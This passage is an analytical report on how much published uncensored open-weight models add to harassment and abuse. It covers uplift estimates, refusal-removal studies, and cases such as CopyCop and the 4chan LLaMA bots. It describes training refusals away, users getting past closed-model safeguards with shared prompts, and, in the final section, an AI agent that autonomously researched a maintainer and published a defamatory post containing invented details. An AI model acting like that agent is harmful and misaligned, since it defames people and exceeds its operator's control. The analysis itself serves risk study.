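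Companies that run models for paying customers have mostly avoided uncensored ones. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. People who wanted another generally had to download it and run it themselves, which meant no company could cut them off.

### How willing the altered models are

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models with names, tags or descriptions that suggested someone had weakened their safety training. As of 9 September 2025, the search found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold one model or several versions of it) from 1,303 accounts. That was less than half a percent of the roughly two million models on the site. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models adapted for interactive fiction that still refuse many requests.

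He then tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests, including requests for fraud, disinformation and prejudice. GPT-5 judged the replies, and its judgments on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.7% of a sample of 300. On average the altered models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The average for the unaltered models would be about 14% without one DeepSeek model, which complied with 39%.

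The gap is too large to be explained by Sokhansanj's choice of models, but 80% is not an estimate for all 8,608. He favoured large and recent models within each family, so all 20 he tested had about 14 billion weights or more, while the most common size in the survey was 8.1 billion. Size made no consistent difference among those 20. Some of the requests were also unsafe only by the standards of Chinese regulation, such as requests for political writing about Taiwan.

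For abusive bots, the differences between kinds of request matter more than the average. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including help with fraud, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for prejudiced text rose the least of any category. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who alter models may not make prejudice a priority. None of his categories covered harassment of a named person, so the study offers little direct evidence about the kind of bot that Florence ran. The compliance rate also counts a clumsy threat the same as a convincing one, because it measures only whether a model answers.

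Newer models can be even more compliant. In September 2026, Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safety restrictions were removed, according to Stokel-Walker. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it doesn't release, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the result is consistent with Sokhansanj's findings from a year earlier, when the most compliant model answered nearly everything.

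### Why a few accounts supply most of the downloads

Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in Sokhansanj's survey, though figures were missing for about a tenth of the models. The top five accounts received 60.6% of those downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. The top five averaged about 5.2 million downloads each, while accounts outside the top twenty averaged fewer than 5,000.

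The paper's abstract instead attributes over 60% of downloads to the top 5% of providers. That must be a slip for the top five accounts, because 20 accounts, only 1.5% of the 1,303, already have 85.8% of downloads. Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page correction in January, which Drexel University's catalogue lists without describing the changes.

The busiest account, which seems to belong to one person, held 1,593 repositories and had 9.2 million downloads. Several of the largest accounts specialise in converting models, including ones that other people have altered, into formats that are easier to run. One person can convert a model once, and serving the file to another thousand people costs almost nothing. Users also have a reason to return to an account whose files worked last time.

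Sokhansanj thinks the pattern shows that making a reliable uncensored model takes expertise and resources. That was a reasonable explanation in 2025, but automatic tools have since weakened it. If the same few accounts still dominate, convenience and reputation are probably the main reasons. Whatever the reason, one prolific publisher's decision can affect far more people than a typical hobbyist's.

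### What the counts leave out

The number of uncensored models on Hugging Face has clearly grown, though most of the published counts aren't directly comparable. The exceptions are two NPR figures published by WYSU, which show a roughly tenfold rise in abliterated models, from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models in July 2026, but includes those with other labels, such as "uncensored". Sokhansanj's earlier total is higher, at 8,608, because he used a much longer list of search terms.

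Easier tools probably explain some of that rise, but not all of it. Sokhansanj found that new altered models appeared fastest in the second half of 2024, well before the recent surge of interest in automatic tools. Releases tended to jump after companies published new open-weight models and to slow when fewer came out. The repository count also overstates the number of new alterations, because it goes up whenever someone uploads an existing uncensored model in another format.

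Download counts are even harder to interpret. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone who loads the same model onto a new rented cloud computer every morning may add 365 downloads in a year. The counts can also understate use, because one person can download a model once and then run it for thousands of others or pass on copies. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected his data, nearly as many as all the altered models combined.

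Even a perfect count of users would not show how many of them are abusers. NPR found people using abliterated models to make pornography, but was also told that the models help with cybersecurity research and that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says most of the demand is for legitimate research. Neither he nor his critics can verify this, because the models run on people's own computers, where the developers and Hugging Face cannot see what anyone asks.

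## How much a publication adds to what people could already do

The marginal uplift of a publication is the harm people do after it appears, minus the harm they would have done over the same period without it. Download counts would not measure this even if everyone who downloaded an uncensored model used it to abuse people, because some of them would have found another way to do it. Nobody can observe how much harm people would have done without the publication, so any estimate depends on a *baseline*, the tools and knowledge they would have had without it.

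Researchers use "uplift" in several ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, an American policy research organisation, applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help AI might give bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. The meaning here is closest to "marginal risk", which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines as the extra risk of misuse that open-weight models bring compared with closed models, older technology or another reference point.

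*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is not well defined without a description of the actor and their motives and resources. The same model weights may help a hobbyist a great deal and a professional not at all, so uplift has to be estimated separately for each.

### A formula, and an example with invented numbers

For each group of people who would like to build a harmful bot, let *N* be the number who try in a year, *p* the chance that one of them succeeds without the publication, *q* the chance with it, and *h* the harm that one working bot does. The yearly uplift is the sum over all the groups:

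*U* = Σ *N* × (*q* − *p*) × *h*

This version assumes that the publication changes only how many bots people build. A skilled builder who would have succeeded anyway may use a better model to build a more harmful bot. If the harm per bot rises from *h* to *k*, the added harm from that group is *N* × (*q* × *k* − *p* × *h*) instead. Publicity may also raise *N* by giving people an idea they would not have had.

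Often a publication only brings harm forward, because somebody else would have released something equivalent later. If the equivalent would have arrived after *T* years, the uplift is

*T* × Σ *N* × (*q* − *p*) × *h*.

Even if a similar release would have come later anyway, the people whom bots harass before then are still additional victims. But if an abuser would otherwise have waited for the later release and done the same damage then, the total harm does not increase, and the main loss is the time that platforms and victims would have had to prepare.

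The following table uses invented numbers for a publisher who releases the weights of a harassment model but no posting software. It measures harm by the number of people a bot harasses.

| Group (invented figures) | People who try in a year | Chance of success without the release | Chance with it | Victims per bot | Added victims per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 90% | 92% | 10 | 20 |
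| Hobbyist | 2,000 | 20% | 30% | 4 | 800 |
| Unskilled | 50,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 | 200 |
| Total | | | | | 1,020 |

Skilled builders make the most harmful bots in this example but account for only 2% of the added victims, since nearly all of them would have succeeded anyway. Doubling the harm their bots do would add 20 victims. The total depends far more on the success rate of unskilled people, where each extra percentage point adds 500 victims. If the publisher also released simple posting software, and 3% of unskilled people then succeeded, the total would rise to 2,270 with the other groups unchanged.

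The baseline matters at least as much. If a similar model was already easy to download, and the new one raised each group's chance of success by only a tenth as much, the total would fall to 102. If no such model existed yet but one would have come out three months later, the total would be 255. So the answer depends mostly on *q* − *p*, the rise in the chance of success, especially among people with little skill, and nobody has measured that rise for harassment bots.

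### Whether people could do it anyway

In defending GPT-4chan, Kilcher in effect claimed that *q* − *p* was close to zero. He asked his critics to name a harm that people couldn't cause with "gpt-2 or gpt-j (or a regex for that matter)", according to The Gradient. A regex is a short rule for matching patterns in text, so he meant that older models, or even a simple script, would be enough. He conceded that "the effect of more information is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. He also pointed out that most websites require users to log in and that even 4chan had blocked him, obstacles that his model would not help anyone get past.

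The remark about a script is only partly right. A script can fill a board with slurs, but it can't reply to what someone has just said, and users would probably notice the repetition sooner than they noticed Kilcher's bots. GPT-2 and GPT-J are better examples of existing tools, because people could already fine-tune them on abusive text.

Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had explained roughly how he made the model, supplied a finished copy and linked to code for running it. He wrote that those steps are "not at all trivial for many people", even if the posting software is the hardest part. GPT-4chan also saved bot builders the work of making GPT-J abusive themselves, and press coverage made the idea easy to find.

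Kilcher and Kurenkov were largely talking about different people. People who already knew how to fine-tune a model gained little from GPT-4chan, as Kilcher said. Kurenkov had in mind people who could program but knew little about AI, and in 2022 GPT-4chan probably did save them a good deal of work. For people who couldn't program at all, Kilcher has the better argument, because he withheld the posting software they would have needed.

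Jonathan Mannhart, another critic on Twitter, compared Kilcher to someone who likes polluting the air and keeps asking for one case of lung cancer that his smoke has caused. The analogy is apt on the question of evidence, because a small, widely spread harm may leave no case that anyone can trace to its source. The lack of a known victim is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

The comparison with smoke is less useful for judging the size of the harm. The hundredth chimney may add as much smoke as the first, but the hundredth uncensored model adds much less harm than the first because an abuser needs only one. Anna Rogers, an AI researcher, used a similar comparison, with passive smoking, to make a different point, which was that people on the forum still had to read the posts whether a language model or a regex wrote them. That is a good answer to Kilcher about his own bots, but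 it does not settle how much the published weights added to what people could already do.

### How each release changes the baseline for the next

Because one model can substitute for another, each publisher in a series can truthfully say that it added very little, even if the releases together add a lot. Suppose that the 2,000 hobbyists in the invented example start with a 20% chance of success, and that each new release raises it by two percentage points. Each release then adds 160 victims a year, which its author might reasonably call small compared with the 1,600 people whom hobbyists' bots were already harassing. After ten releases, the chance is 40% and the number of victims has doubled.

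In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of one of OpenAI's own releases, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Otherwise, a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level of capability without any one of them standing out.

One remedy is to calculate how much a release adds in two ways, once against everything available on the day of release and once against what was available on a fixed earlier date. The first figure is relevant to an author who wants to know whether withholding a particular model would help anybody. The second is more useful to a hosting site or a government, which can set one rule for many releases and so shouldn't treat each as if the others were inevitable.

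Anticipated releases create a similar difficulty. If two people are about to publish equivalent models, each can conclude that their own choice makes no difference because the other will publish anyway, yet if both held back, neither model would be public. The timing formula helps a little because it requires them to estimate how soon the alternative will appear, but they can't use it to check whether the other person is bluffing.

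### Choosing what to compare with

The simplest baseline is a world in which the abuser does nothing. Comparing against it measures the full harm of a bot, which is what matters when judging the person who ran it. But it exaggerates what the publisher of the model contributed, because an abuser may harass people even without a bot, as Florence harassed women long before he had a chatbot.

It is fairer to compare a toxic language model with a person who writes abuse by hand. Kilcher's ten bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. A person writing one post a minute for eight hours would produce 480, so matching the bots would take about 31 people. A language model therefore saves a lot of labour for someone who wants to flood a forum, but much less for someone who wants to frighten one former partner, since a few messages a day may be enough and the abuser can easily write them.

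Mainstream chatbots are a third possible baseline. For *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, in March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues collected over half a million outputs from the model behind ChatGPT while instructing it to speak as various people. Some personas made it up to six times as toxic. Its remarks about countries, religions and other subjects averaged 0.11 on Perspective API's toxicity scale from 0 to 1 without a persona, and more than 0.6 with a generic unpleasant one. When asked outright for something toxic, it complied 13% of the time without a persona and over 90% with an unpleasant one.

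These figures describe bad cases rather than typical use, because most of the requests invited criticism and the researchers kept the highest score from several attempts. Developers have also replaced that model many times since. Still, someone who wanted insulting text in 2023 could get it from a leading company's product without waiting for anyone to publish a toxic model, although OpenAI could see the requests and close the account.

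The best baseline for chat characters is probably the websites that already offer them. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026, Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested characters on 16 popular platforms using 5,000 questions across 16 categories of harm. On each platform, they tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others chosen at random. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. The characters gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open-weight models.

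Even the safest platform gave unsafe answers to nearly 39% of the questions, and the least safe to about 80%, whereas every general-purpose model stayed below 25%. In the category covering unfair portrayals of groups, the general-purpose models were almost always safe, while the typical platform gave unsafe answers about 60% of the time. Popular characters were less safe than the random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, though the difference was statistically significant on only eight. Wei and colleagues suspect that strict safety measures make characters less appealing, which would give companies a reason to avoid such measures.

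The researchers chose the harder questions in an existing benchmark, so the 65.1% is not the rate in ordinary conversation. They also point out that an unsafe answer isn't always a bad one in fiction, where a world of inoffensive characters would be dull. These characters normally talk only to people who visit the site, so they are a poor substitute for a bot that posts on other people's forums. But for someone who wants a character that will encourage hatred in a willing user, the platforms provide the model, the software and an audience. One of them gets over 100 million visits a month. A newly published toxic model would add little to what these platforms provide, unless one of them adopted it.

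### The models that people can already download

Anyone who can install a chat program can already run open-weight models, including thousands that have been modified not to refuse requests. These models are the most demanding baseline for a new uncensored model, which adds little unless it does something better than they do. A model trained on a hateful forum might do so by imitating the forum's slang and habits more closely than a modified general-purpose chatbot can.

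The stock of open-weight models keeps improving. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far they trail the best closed models. He takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

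The gap depends partly on the date of the measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and may favor a low estimate, but the research group Epoch AI also puts the average at about four months. The gap also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI finds a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity alone. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

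The lag of a few months between closed models and models people can run themselves hardly matters for plain abuse, because insulting someone does not take a leading model. GPT-4chan wrote well enough in 2022 to pass for several human users. The lag matters more for bots that research a victim, manage accounts or keep a deception going for weeks. A company can cut off a customer who uses a closed model this way, but on current trends people will be able to run a similarly capable model on their own machines within three to seven months. Over that period, a hobbyist's altered model probably adds less to what people can already do than the next big open-weight release from a company.

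### Kapoor's six steps, applied to a harassment model

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. Co-author Percy Liang had earlier circulated the statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to voice-cloning scams, and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. None of the seven was about harassment by text, but the steps apply just as well to a hypothetical model fine-tuned to harass named people and released as weights.

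The analysis starts by identifying who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Kapoor and colleagues complain that discussions of cybersecurity often lump together dangers that need separate analysis, and discussions of "toxic bots" do too. A stalker like Florence has private information about one woman and years to spend. Someone who floods a forum knows nothing about the other users but needs a supply of working accounts. The hypothetical model would help the stalker more.

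Stalking was already a serious risk before open-weight models, as Florence's campaign shows. An analyst would want to know how many such campaigns happen each year and how many people each one affects. Without those figures, a case that involves a chatbot can look like a new kind of harm when only the tool has changed.

The third step is to list the existing defences, such as blocking, moderation, limits on new accounts and harassment law. Some work whether a person or a machine writes the message. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which catch phishing messages from both, and a limit on posts per account is similar. Other defences will probably be less effective against bots. For example, victims sometimes wait for an abuser to get bored, which won't happen with a bot.

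Kapoor and colleagues only then look for evidence of marginal risk, and they worked through two cases. They rated the risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They rated it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models had made it easy for people without editing skills to produce images of a chosen person, and several incidents had already done clear harm.

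Abusers can aim harassing text at one person, as they can with fake images. But making a convincing fake photograph used to take some skill with image-editing software, whereas nearly anyone can write a threat. Any help the model gives abusers must therefore come from something else, such as holding conversations with dozens of strangers at once while posing as the victim. An ordinary uncensored model can probably do that too, so there is little evidence that this particular model adds a large risk.

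The fifth step is to consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. For images, Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping the spread of general-purpose models was no longer feasible, but that sites could remove models tailored to making sexual images of people. Sites could also remove a harassment model, although its users could switch to a general uncensored one. Text output is harder to remove than images, because platforms can recognise a known image when somebody uploads it again, but a model can word the same threat differently every time.

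Finally, the analyst has to state the assumptions behind the estimate. For the harassment model, the most important are probably that comparable models will stay available, that nobody will package this one with easy-to-use posting software, and that platforms will keep limiting automated accounts. If any of these is wrong, the estimate could change a great deal.

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its main use is to show where people disagree. Kilcher, for example, said a lot about defences and existing tools, while his critics concentrated on the threat.

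### Trials with and without the model

The most direct way to measure *q* − *p* is a randomised trial. Researchers give a group of people a task, let a randomly chosen half use the AI system, and compare how many in each half succeed. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six concerned biology, and others covered software, cybersecurity, medicine and social science. Seven examined whether AI might help an attacker do serious harm.

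There appears to be no published trial of this kind on harassment. The closest is probably *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India on whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs and decisions about public policy, money and health. Those experiments measure a model's effect on the person talking to it, so they are relevant to *h*, the harm per bot, but they do not show whether the model helps anybody build a bot.

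Two biology trials give an idea of what a harassment trial might find. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult problems at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

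That second trial had so few successes that it can't rule out a moderate benefit, and the group with language models did get further through most of the individual steps. But the contrast suggests that help with knowledge and writing does not automatically carry over to practical work. Building a harassment bot involves both, since writing the abuse resembles the problems at the computer, while getting accounts and keeping them open is closer to the laboratory work, where things go wrong for reasons a chatbot may not foresee.

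Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting risky information from mainstream models despite the safeguards. If the same is true of abusive text, a trial that compared an uncensored model with internet access alone would overstate how much the model adds. The trial should include a second comparison group that uses an ordinary chatbot.

A harassment trial would not need real victims. Volunteers could try to set up a bot on a closed copy of a forum, with invented characters as its targets. The harder problem is the number of volunteers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p* to *q* at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

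7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

people in each group. For the hobbyists in the invented example, whose chance rises from 20% to 30%, that is about 290. For the unskilled, whose chance rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, it is about 2,900. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which would take about 70% more people. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 participants. The number that matters most in the example is therefore also the most expensive to measure.

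Trials are also slow. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during a single biology trial. Paskov and colleagues' experts said that the baseline also shifts as people in the comparison group get used to working with AI. A result from two years ago may therefore rest on an outdated baseline.

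### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can get a quicker answer by attacking its own model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues altered the larger one to see how dangerous an expert could make it. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong measure, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. They trained the model until it refused almost no harmful requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

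Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with models already available. It was weaker overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, but in biology it was about as good as the best existing open-weight models or slightly better. The additional training in cybersecurity made little difference. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology. OpenAI released it but did not publish the altered versions.

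The comparison was cautious in that Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated the baseline and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they judged marginal risk by test scores alone, and they acknowledge that ease of use may matter too. Leaving out ease of use would be a serious omission for harassment, where the least skilled people are the most likely to gain from a release. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model.

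The study did not cover harassment. Someone who has made a toxic model could run a much cheaper version that does. They would give the same abusive tasks to their own model and to a few uncensored models that are already free to download, then have people compare the results without knowing which model wrote what. If the new model did no better, its developer would have some evidence that it adds little. If it did much better at impersonating a particular person or keeping up a long deception, the developer would learn this before releasing the weights, which cannot be recalled once they are public.

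## What recorded misuse shows

Nobody has run a trial on harassment bots, so the best evidence about real abusers comes from cases recorded by journalists, security companies and victims. A case can show that someone used a published model or method. Showing that they needed it is harder, because that depends on what they would have used instead. The harm is often hardest to show, because people who study bots seldom hear from the people the bots reached.

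### CopyCop's own servers

CopyCop, a Russian influence network, set up more than 300 fake news sites in the first nine months of 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about online threats, judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

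The network is mainly political deception meant to weaken Western support for Ukraine, but it overlaps with harassment where the sites smear named people. One site used an apparently forged document to suggest that Ukraine's president was paying journalists to attack Donald Trump, and named a Washington Post correspondent as a key figure. A fake video accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. Another article appeared under the name of a real Romanian journalist.

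CopyCop relied on commercial AI in 2024. Recorded Future thinks it has very likely since moved to uncensored models on its own servers, and the evidence is fairly good. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune them with, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. In March, a login page for a program for chatting with self-hosted models appeared on a site linked to him. In June, he told French television that he ran his own models, and the footage shows a script that calls software for running them. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for his servers. Much of this evidence comes from Dougan himself, who has a record of trolling researchers who follow him, but the login page and the Treasury's account do not depend on his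 word.

The evidence about which model he used is much weaker. An article on one of the sites contained a leftover message from the model, with January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Recorded Future judged the closest match to be a Llama model with eight billion weights and a cutoff of March 2023, and then looked up the two most popular uncensored versions. It writes in its summary that CopyCop is "likely" using both, but in the detailed discussion it concludes only that the network is "potentially" using one of them.

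CopyCop probably used an uncensored Llama, but its connection to any particular published file is a guess. A model's answer about its own knowledge cutoff is often wrong, as Recorded Future acknowledges, and a model's popularity shows only what a typical user would choose. Dougan also talked about further fine-tuning, so his final model may not be one that others can download.

CopyCop probably didn't need that uncensored model. It was already publishing with commercial AI, and with money from military intelligence it could easily have paid someone to remove a model's refusals. The hobbyists who published uncensored versions saved it a little work at most. Meta's release of the original weights mattered more, because without open weights from Meta or another company, CopyCop would have had to keep using AI from firms that could cut it off.

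The operators also seem to have used the language model for fairly routine work. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had so far carried only news from other sources that a model had rewritten. These articles make a site look like a working newspaper until the operators want to use it for a smear. Recorded Future attributes the smears mostly to a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and sometimes to Dougan. The smears rely on faked videos, forged documents and invented whistleblowers, which sympathetic influencers then spread. The model made it easy to add sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, but a commercial model could have done that too.

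Recorded Future found the network's methods broadly unchanged, with only marginal improvements, including the use of self-hosted models. Those models may also have made the work worse in one respect, because some articles were published with the model's requests for clarification or comments on how objective its rewrite was left in the text. Recorded Future suspects that removing refusals damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. That is possible, but unaltered small models make such mistakes too.

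CopyCop's stories routinely reach the third and fourth of the six levels on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads beyond its starting point. The rating covers the whole campaign, and nobody has measured how much the model contributed to that spread, though its share was probably small.

CopyCop clearly gained privacy by running its own model. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed one Russian and one Iranian operation that had used its models to support fake journalists and a think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers the operators' internal reporting and how they created their fakes, as well as what they published. Recorded Future had no such access to CopyCop and worked from leftover text, a login page and a few frames of television. It still found hundreds of CopyCop's sites by tracing shared servers and registrations, so an operation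 that leaves its AI provider can still be found, although no company can close its account.

### Altered LLaMA models on 4chan

In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA models, but only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, reports that users of the site wrote tutorials for one another and had altered versions running within about two weeks of the leak. One chatbot repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others were crude stereotypes of a Black woman and a young left-wing activist, apparently for users to mock. Meta asked for the download link to be removed, but customised models and screenshots of conversations kept appearing.

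These users ran the leaked weights, but they may not have needed to change them. Siegel worked mainly from screenshots and did not know what training, if any, had produced the bots. He reports that users claimed to have got around LLaMA's safety features, but the original LLaMA was a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse requests. A written description of a character might have been enough to produce the bots. For at least one of the characters, users also used Character.AI, a commercial service that kept its weights private.

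Siegel does not report that any of these bots deceived or harassed anyone. He worried that they would harden the prejudices of people who chatted with them. That is plausible, but nobody measured it. He also warned that far-right groups might one day have bots pose as real users in forums. Kilcher had already done this on the same site a year earlier, though as a prank.

The episode is better evidence about how much skill people need to customise a model. In 2022 Kurenkov thought that many people who could program lacked the skill to fine-tune one. Less than a year later, anonymous hobbyists were teaching one another to run and customise a new model within days of getting it. Siegel presumed they were amateurs, and their tutorials would have helped people with less experience than they had.

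### Harmful characters and the people who share them

By early 2025, users could make an abusive chat character on a website in minutes, without running a model themselves. In March 2025, Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, published *Character Flaws*, which examines five of the most popular platforms for this. The company searched them for characters that sexualised minors, encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, or promoted hatred or violent extremism. It also studied the communities that made these characters, using public Discord servers, an archive of 4chan, and 20,000 posts from each of eight sections of Reddit.

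The analysts found over 10,000 characters that presented as sexualised minors. Nearly all were on one platform, which had 7,140 with one label and around 4,000 with another. They found just over 100 on the other four platforms. All five could use much the same language models, so one company's lax rules probably explain more of the total than the availability of models does.

Some of these characters worked with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to their pages, and so did not depend on open weights. Users got past the safeguards with instructions that other people had written. Graphika also found eight services on 4chan that helped people access closed models. Some users resold access keys, against the companies' terms.

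Open-weight models were the other option. Some pages listed them alongside ChatGPT, and more skilled users ran altered versions on their own computers. So in early 2025, many of these users found open weights convenient but did not need them. They would need them more if the companies got better at blocking such requests or shutting down stolen accounts.

The communities mostly shared know-how, in small pieces from many authors. Users saved guides on outside websites because 4chan deletes its old threads. Together, the guides form a recipe that no single person could withdraw. Users also ranked new models by how well they handled explicit role-play. They had held weekly competitions for new characters since 2021, and some of the most skilled took requests, so a newcomer could get a custom character without understanding how any of it worked.

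Communities that encourage eating disorders and self-harm long predate chatbots, and Graphika found that they adopted chatbots early. Members used X and Tumblr to share advice on making characters that act as companions or harsh "coaches". One such character on Character.AI had over 15,000 chats. Graphika's analysts also easily got similar text from leading companies' general-purpose chatbots.

Characters that promoted hatred or violent extremism were far rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform out of tens or hundreds of thousands. They included six versions of Adolf Hitler and at least three of George Floyd, the Black man a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. Those without a sexual purpose seemed to be the work of individuals, with no community behind them.

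Graphika found characters by searching for keywords, and some makers used odd spellings to avoid moderators, so all these figures are probably too low. But the sexualised characters were undercounted too, and undercounting is unlikely to explain a gap between dozens and thousands. The people who had the models and the know-how mostly wanted something other than hate speech. Graphika counted characters and sometimes chats, but did not study what happened to their users.

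### Uncensored models as a business

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that published weights end up in products. They searched seven online directories of AI tools and identified the models behind 188 web applications, 52 of which used at least one uncensored model. Another 229 applications on GitHub also used uncensored models, and most of them offered unrestricted chat. One of the web services reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

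They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building substitutes for paid criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. Published weights became much more useful once somebody was willing to teach beginners, as had happened on 4chan two years earlier.

Some of the figures are less alarming than they look because Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper filters and safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Their most popular example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that Mistral AI released for general use. Some of the 52 web applications may therefore run on models that nobody altered for harmful purposes.

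A business probably needs published weights more than a hobbyist does. Someone who makes a character for fun can switch to another stolen key when a company blocks the first. A service with paying customers needs a model that will still work next month, and companies that host models for others have mostly avoided uncensored ones.

The harmful applications in the study fell into four groups: sexual role-play, sexual stories, hacking and malicious code. Harassment was not among them, although sellers of harassment services could presumably have advertised in the same places. Its absence is mild evidence of little trade in such services, but not evidence about people like Florence, who harass someone they know and have nothing to sell.

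### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, the AI agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib. Nobody can connect the attack to a toxic or uncensored model. The AI Incident Database lists the underlying model as unidentified, and the operator reported using several. The operator is known to have taken only a program for running agents and part of a personality file from others.

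*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent went through Shambaugh's past work on the library and argued in its post that he was a hypocrite. It wrote that he had rejected its code out of insecurity and fear of competition, and called this prejudice. It also searched the web for personal information to use against him and presented invented details as fact.

The program was OpenClaw. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on a person's own computer and takes actions without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful with full access to its owner's digital life, including email, files, a browser and chat apps. A language model by itself would only have produced text when asked, but OpenClaw enabled it to look Shambaugh up, write the post and put it on a blog. Shambaugh worked out from its GitHub record that it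 did all this within the first eight hours of a 59-hour period of continuous activity.

The agent's tone came from its personality file. OpenClaw's default file encourages the model to be resourceful, have opinions and rewrite the file as it goes along. The operator's version was more combative, but it also included instructions to behave decently and keep private information private. The operator could not say when two of the most provocative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself, as Shambaugh points out. If so, the personality that produced the attack grew out of a published template, some additions by the operator and whatever the agent had read since, without anyone designing it.

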